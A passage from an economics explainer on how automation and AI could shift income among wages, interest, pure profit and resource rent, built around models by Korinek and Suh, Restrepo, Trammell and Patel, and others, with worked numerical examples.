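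Competition removes only the pure profit. Other firms that can raise money at 10 per cent would build similar plants, and the price of robots would fall until a new plant earned just 10 per cent. The return would not stay below that, because nobody would build new plants. The rent survives because rivals cannot copy the site. In these terms, the 31.7 per cent that owners earn in Steedman's workerless economy is all interest. Ross argues that competition pushes the price of robot-made goods down to their cost, which is correct if the cost includes interest.

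Pure profit can last for years if rivals are slow to catch up. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Korinek and Suh think that computing power may earn very high returns at first and only an ordinary return once firms have built enough of it. Returns had not fallen to that level by June 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in an interview with Imas and the economist Philip Trammell that an Nvidia H100 chip cost more to rent than three years earlier, although better chips had come out since. Pure profit can also be negative. In one case in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation costs firms more than it brings in, so owners earn less on their wealth than productive capital yields.

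### How easily machines replace workers

The split of income between workers and owners as machines accumulate depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap one input for another when relative prices change. If wages rise by 5 per cent relative to the cost of machines and firms then use 10 per cent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 2.5 per cent more, it is 0.5.

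Suppose workers receive 60 per cent of income and machine owners 40 per cent. The table shows what happens if the number of machines doubles while the workforce stays the same, and the labour share after ten such doublings.

| Elasticity | Change in wage | Change in return per machine | Labour share after one doubling | Labour share after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +56% | −61% | 75% | 99.9% |
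| 1 | +32% | −34% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | +17% | −18% | 51% | 4% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 43% | 0.1% |

When the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 0.5, extra machines mostly make workers scarcer, so owners as a group lose by accumulating them. At an elasticity of 2, extra machines raise workers' earnings but reduce their share of total income. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives a numerical example with this elasticity, in which more AI raises the wage and lowers the labour share. At an unlimited elasticity, a machine can do whatever a worker does, so the return on machines never falls.

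Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has long been above 1, so capital's share of income keeps rising as the rich accumulate more of it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel say they think he was wrong about the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They add that if it did, accumulation alone could have sustained growth and each new technology would have sped it up. Instead, the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries. But Trammell and Patel expect Piketty to be right about the future. Tools such as hammers lose value when there are too few workers to use them, and they expect robots that need no workers to remove this limit.

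This evidence seems good for the machines economists have been able to study, but it does not establish the elasticity for machines that can do everything, which is a question about technology rather than past data.

### When machines can do every task

Korinek and Suh show how a low elasticity of substitution between capital and labour can become unlimited. In their model, output requires many different tasks, and doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another. Machines can do tasks below some level of complexity, while people can do every task. In tasks that both can do, a unit of capital does as much as a unit of labour. The wage is higher than the return on capital as long as workers are scarce in the tasks that only they can do.

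That scarcity ends before full automation. With ten units of capital per worker, it ends when machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, or 91 per cent. Some workers then have to take jobs that machines could do as well, and so every worker earns only what a machine earns. If K is capital, L is labour and A is the output of one unit of either, total output is

Y = A(K + L)

In the simulations, A is 0.5 a year. One worker and ten units of capital then produce 5.5, of which the worker gets 0.5 and the owners get 5, or 0.5 per unit of capital, leaving no pure profit. If the capital doubles, output rises to 10.5 and the return per unit is still 0.5. If the worker leaves, output falls by 0.5 and the return does not change, so interest does not depend on labour.

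In Korinek and Suh's model, a tenth of the capital wears out each year, leaving owners a net return of 40 per cent. Households save 56 per cent of output, and the economy grows by 18 per cent a year. It resembles von Neumann's economy, except that owners consume part of their income, so its growth rate is below the interest rate. Korinek and Suh treat machines and consumer goods as the same good, so they avoid the problem of measuring capital. The 40 per cent return follows from the value they chose for A, the output per unit of capital, so it is an illustration rather than a forecast.

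In this model, with the starting values of the simulations, full automation cuts the wage from about 1.4 to 0.5. Wages rise a little before they collapse if full automation takes 20 years, but collapse after about three years if it takes five. In a scenario where AI quickly automates many tasks but some remain out of reach, wages collapse but begin to recover around the ninth year, once owners have built enough machines to make workers scarce again.

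Wages can also rise for ever if automation never finishes. With the same parameter values, wages keep growing as long as firms automate less than 18 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. If they automated 12 per cent a year, wages would eventually grow by 12 per cent a year and output by 18 per cent. Workers would become richer, but the labour share would still tend to zero.

### A wage set by the cost of computing

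*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar result from weaker assumptions about production. It assumes that a finite amount of computing power can do any kind of work, including physical work through machines, and that computing power grows without limit. Work is a bottleneck if growth would eventually stall without more of it, as with producing energy or maintaining infrastructure. Computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. Other work, which might include hospitality and live performance, may still be done only by people.

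A worker in a bottleneck job earns what it would cost for computers to do the same work. If replacing an hour of someone's work takes ten units of computing and each unit rents for €3, the hourly wage is €30. At a higher wage, firms would switch to computers, and at a lower one, they would hire more people to free up computers for other uses. People in the remaining jobs earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise firms would automate those jobs too.

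Wages therefore have a ceiling while output does not, and the labour share tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the top of that range, ten billion people would supply 10²⁸, so they would receive at most 1 per cent of income once computers supplied 10³⁰. Restrepo uses a 2023 estimate that computers supply 10²¹, and this capacity would have to grow at least 100,000-fold to match ten billion brains.

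Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot end up below those of the economy before automation. If they did, a small group of workers could leave, produce in the old way without computers, and earn more. This is consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations because the starting points differ. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no computers. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers without machines would earn 0.5, the same as under full automation. Their wage of 1.4 comes from the stage in between, when machines make workers more productive but cannot replace them. Present-day workers are at that stage, so Restrepo's proof does not rule out a fall in their wages.

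The proof also fails if production needs land or energy, because the workers who left would have to compete with computers for these resources. Restrepo shows that wages and rents combined would still be no lower, but landowners could gain at the workers' expense.

### Whether capital can grow for ever

Trammell and Patel predict that capital's share of income will rise to 100 per cent once labour is no longer a bottleneck. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that the share may rise but thinks it can reach 100 per cent only under extreme conditions, in which either machines replace people perfectly in every task or capital grows without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if the return on one more machine stays above the return savers demand plus annual depreciation, however many machines there already are.

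Albrecht suggests that savers may want a return of 3 to 5 per cent a year. Cutting-edge AI hardware might also lose 30 per cent of its value a year, mostly because better models replace it, and the same rapid progress that lets machines replace workers makes them obsolete sooner. To cover both, machines would have to return more than 33 per cent a year for ever. If the return dropped below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 per cent.

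The requirement is probably less strict than this, because better models also let the same savings buy more computing next year. But Albrecht is right that a rising share need not reach 1. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* similarly finds that total labour income need not disappear as automation nears completion, if technology makes the remaining workers productive enough or each has enough capital to work with.

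His objection does not show that interest would disappear. When accumulation stops, owners no longer add machines, but they still earn the 3 per cent that savers demand, on top of the cost of replacing old machines. Perfect replacement would not make labour worthless either, as Albrecht suggests, since a worker in Korinek and Suh's model still earns as much as a machine that does the same work.

### Land, energy and ores

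Robots can build more robots, but they can't make more of the ore or sunlight they use. Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals to their model. They assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between minerals and other inputs, so the minerals' owners always receive the same share of output, here a tenth. Doubling the number of machines then raises output by 87 per cent instead of 100, and the return on each machine falls by about 7 per cent.

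With A still at 0.5 and one unit of minerals, the return on capital falls to 14 per cent a year when capital reaches about 118,000 units. That return just covers the 10 per cent of capital that wears out and the 4 per cent that savers demand, so growth stops.

| | Amount a year | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing worn-out machines | 11,800 | 64% |
| Interest | 4,700 | 26% |
| Rent on minerals | 1,800 | 10% |
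| Wage of one worker | 0.14 | 0.0% |

Rent is 10 per cent of output but 28 per cent of net income, which is what is left after replacing machines. If owners were more patient and accepted lower returns, they would keep adding machines, and interest would shrink further. If they accepted any return above zero, nearly all net income would eventually be rent. Interest would then almost disappear because owners saved so much and minerals were scarce, not because nobody worked.

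The income share of land, the fixed factor, can change if the elasticity of substitution between land and machines is not 1. For example, landowners might start with 5 per cent of income and machine owners with 95 per cent. If machines then double ten times, in number or in what each can do, the landowners' share rises to 98 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5 and falls to 0.2 per cent at an elasticity of 2. Rent therefore becomes almost all of income only if machines keep improving or multiplying and cannot easily replace land.

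Trammell and Patel say that natural resources now receive about 5 per cent of world income, much less than in the distant past. They presume that this share will rise to 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories one day fill the world, but think it may stay low for a long time. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) repeats their figure but cites evidence that returns to land have grown significantly in recent decades.

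Rent can also rise because of what people want to buy. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) considers an automated good and a good in fixed supply, such as land in a popular place. Suppose the quantity of the automated good doubles. If an extra unit is then worth less than half as much to buyers as before, they spend less on the good and bid up the rent with the money they save. If it is worth more than half as much, they spend more on the automated good, and the rent falls.

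### Work that people want people to do

Milanovic expected demand to grow for services that buyers prefer a person to provide, and some economists think this preference could keep the labour share high even if machines can do everything. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Trammell, shows how strong this effect could be. In its example, a person gets satisfaction from machine-made goods, K, and human services, L:

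u = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one. Each extra unit of either adds less satisfaction, and only machine-made goods become more plentiful. If each person has one unit of human services, the labour share is 9 per cent when K is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10. Machine owners would end up with almost none of the income, even though their machines produced more than ever. If there were no human services, they would receive all of it.

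In *What will be scarce?*, Imas makes the more modest prediction that spending will move towards a "relational sector" that includes care, teaching, hospitality and crafts. Farming employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent now, because people who could buy food cheaply spent the extra money on other things. Imas cites estimates that rising incomes explain more than three-quarters of such shifts between sectors. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

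Imas also reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, added 44 per cent to the value of a print made by a person and 21 per cent to one made with AI. This is evidence that some buyers care who made a thing, but art prints are an unusually favourable case for finding this preference. Imas accepts that the labour share may fall and claims only that it will not shrink to zero.

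Trammell thinks labour's share of income will probably approach zero, even though he gives an example in which it would not. Beaches, military equipment and patented goods could also stay scarce or valuable. Enjoying human services takes time, and people would give up more by spending it that way if machine-made entertainment improved. Above all, he expects machines to keep inventing new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. People invented cars and smartphones instead. Coca-Cola's original drink made up more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and now accounts for less than a fifth, because rivals brought out other drinks.

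Imas and Trammell both cite work by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive goods. Imas uses this as evidence that growth will raise demand for human work. Trammell points to another of Hubmer's findings, that the American labour share fell as the country grew richer because new technology outweighed the preference for labour-intensive goods. The second finding is more relevant to the dispute, but it comes from an economy in which people still made the machines. In the interview with Patel, Imas said that economists lack the data on consumer demand that would settle the matter.

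### The labour share now

According to Patel, workers received about 60 per cent of income in 2026, roughly the share they have received for a very long time. Trammell and Patel say capital's share in developed countries has moved between 20 and 40 per cent. Economists disagree about whether the labour share has fallen in recent decades. Imas mentioned a paper that finds no fall once the accounting rules are held constant.

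*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites research by Matthew Rognlie showing that much of the measured rise in capital's share comes from housing and from markups of prices over costs. In the terms used here, income from these sources is largely rent and pure profit. A falling labour share is therefore weak evidence that machines are replacing workers.

Human services that people buy for the performer's sake are a small part of the economy. Wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6 per cent of GDP, according to Forethought, while mining is 1.2 per cent. Trammell told Patel that even for American computers and electronics, only about half of the income along the whole supply chain goes to capital.

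If machines could perfectly substitute for workers from now on, the number of machines per worker would have to grow about 150-fold to cut the labour share from 60 to 1 per cent. At the growth rate of 18 per cent a year in Korinek and Suh's simulations, that would take a little under 30 years.
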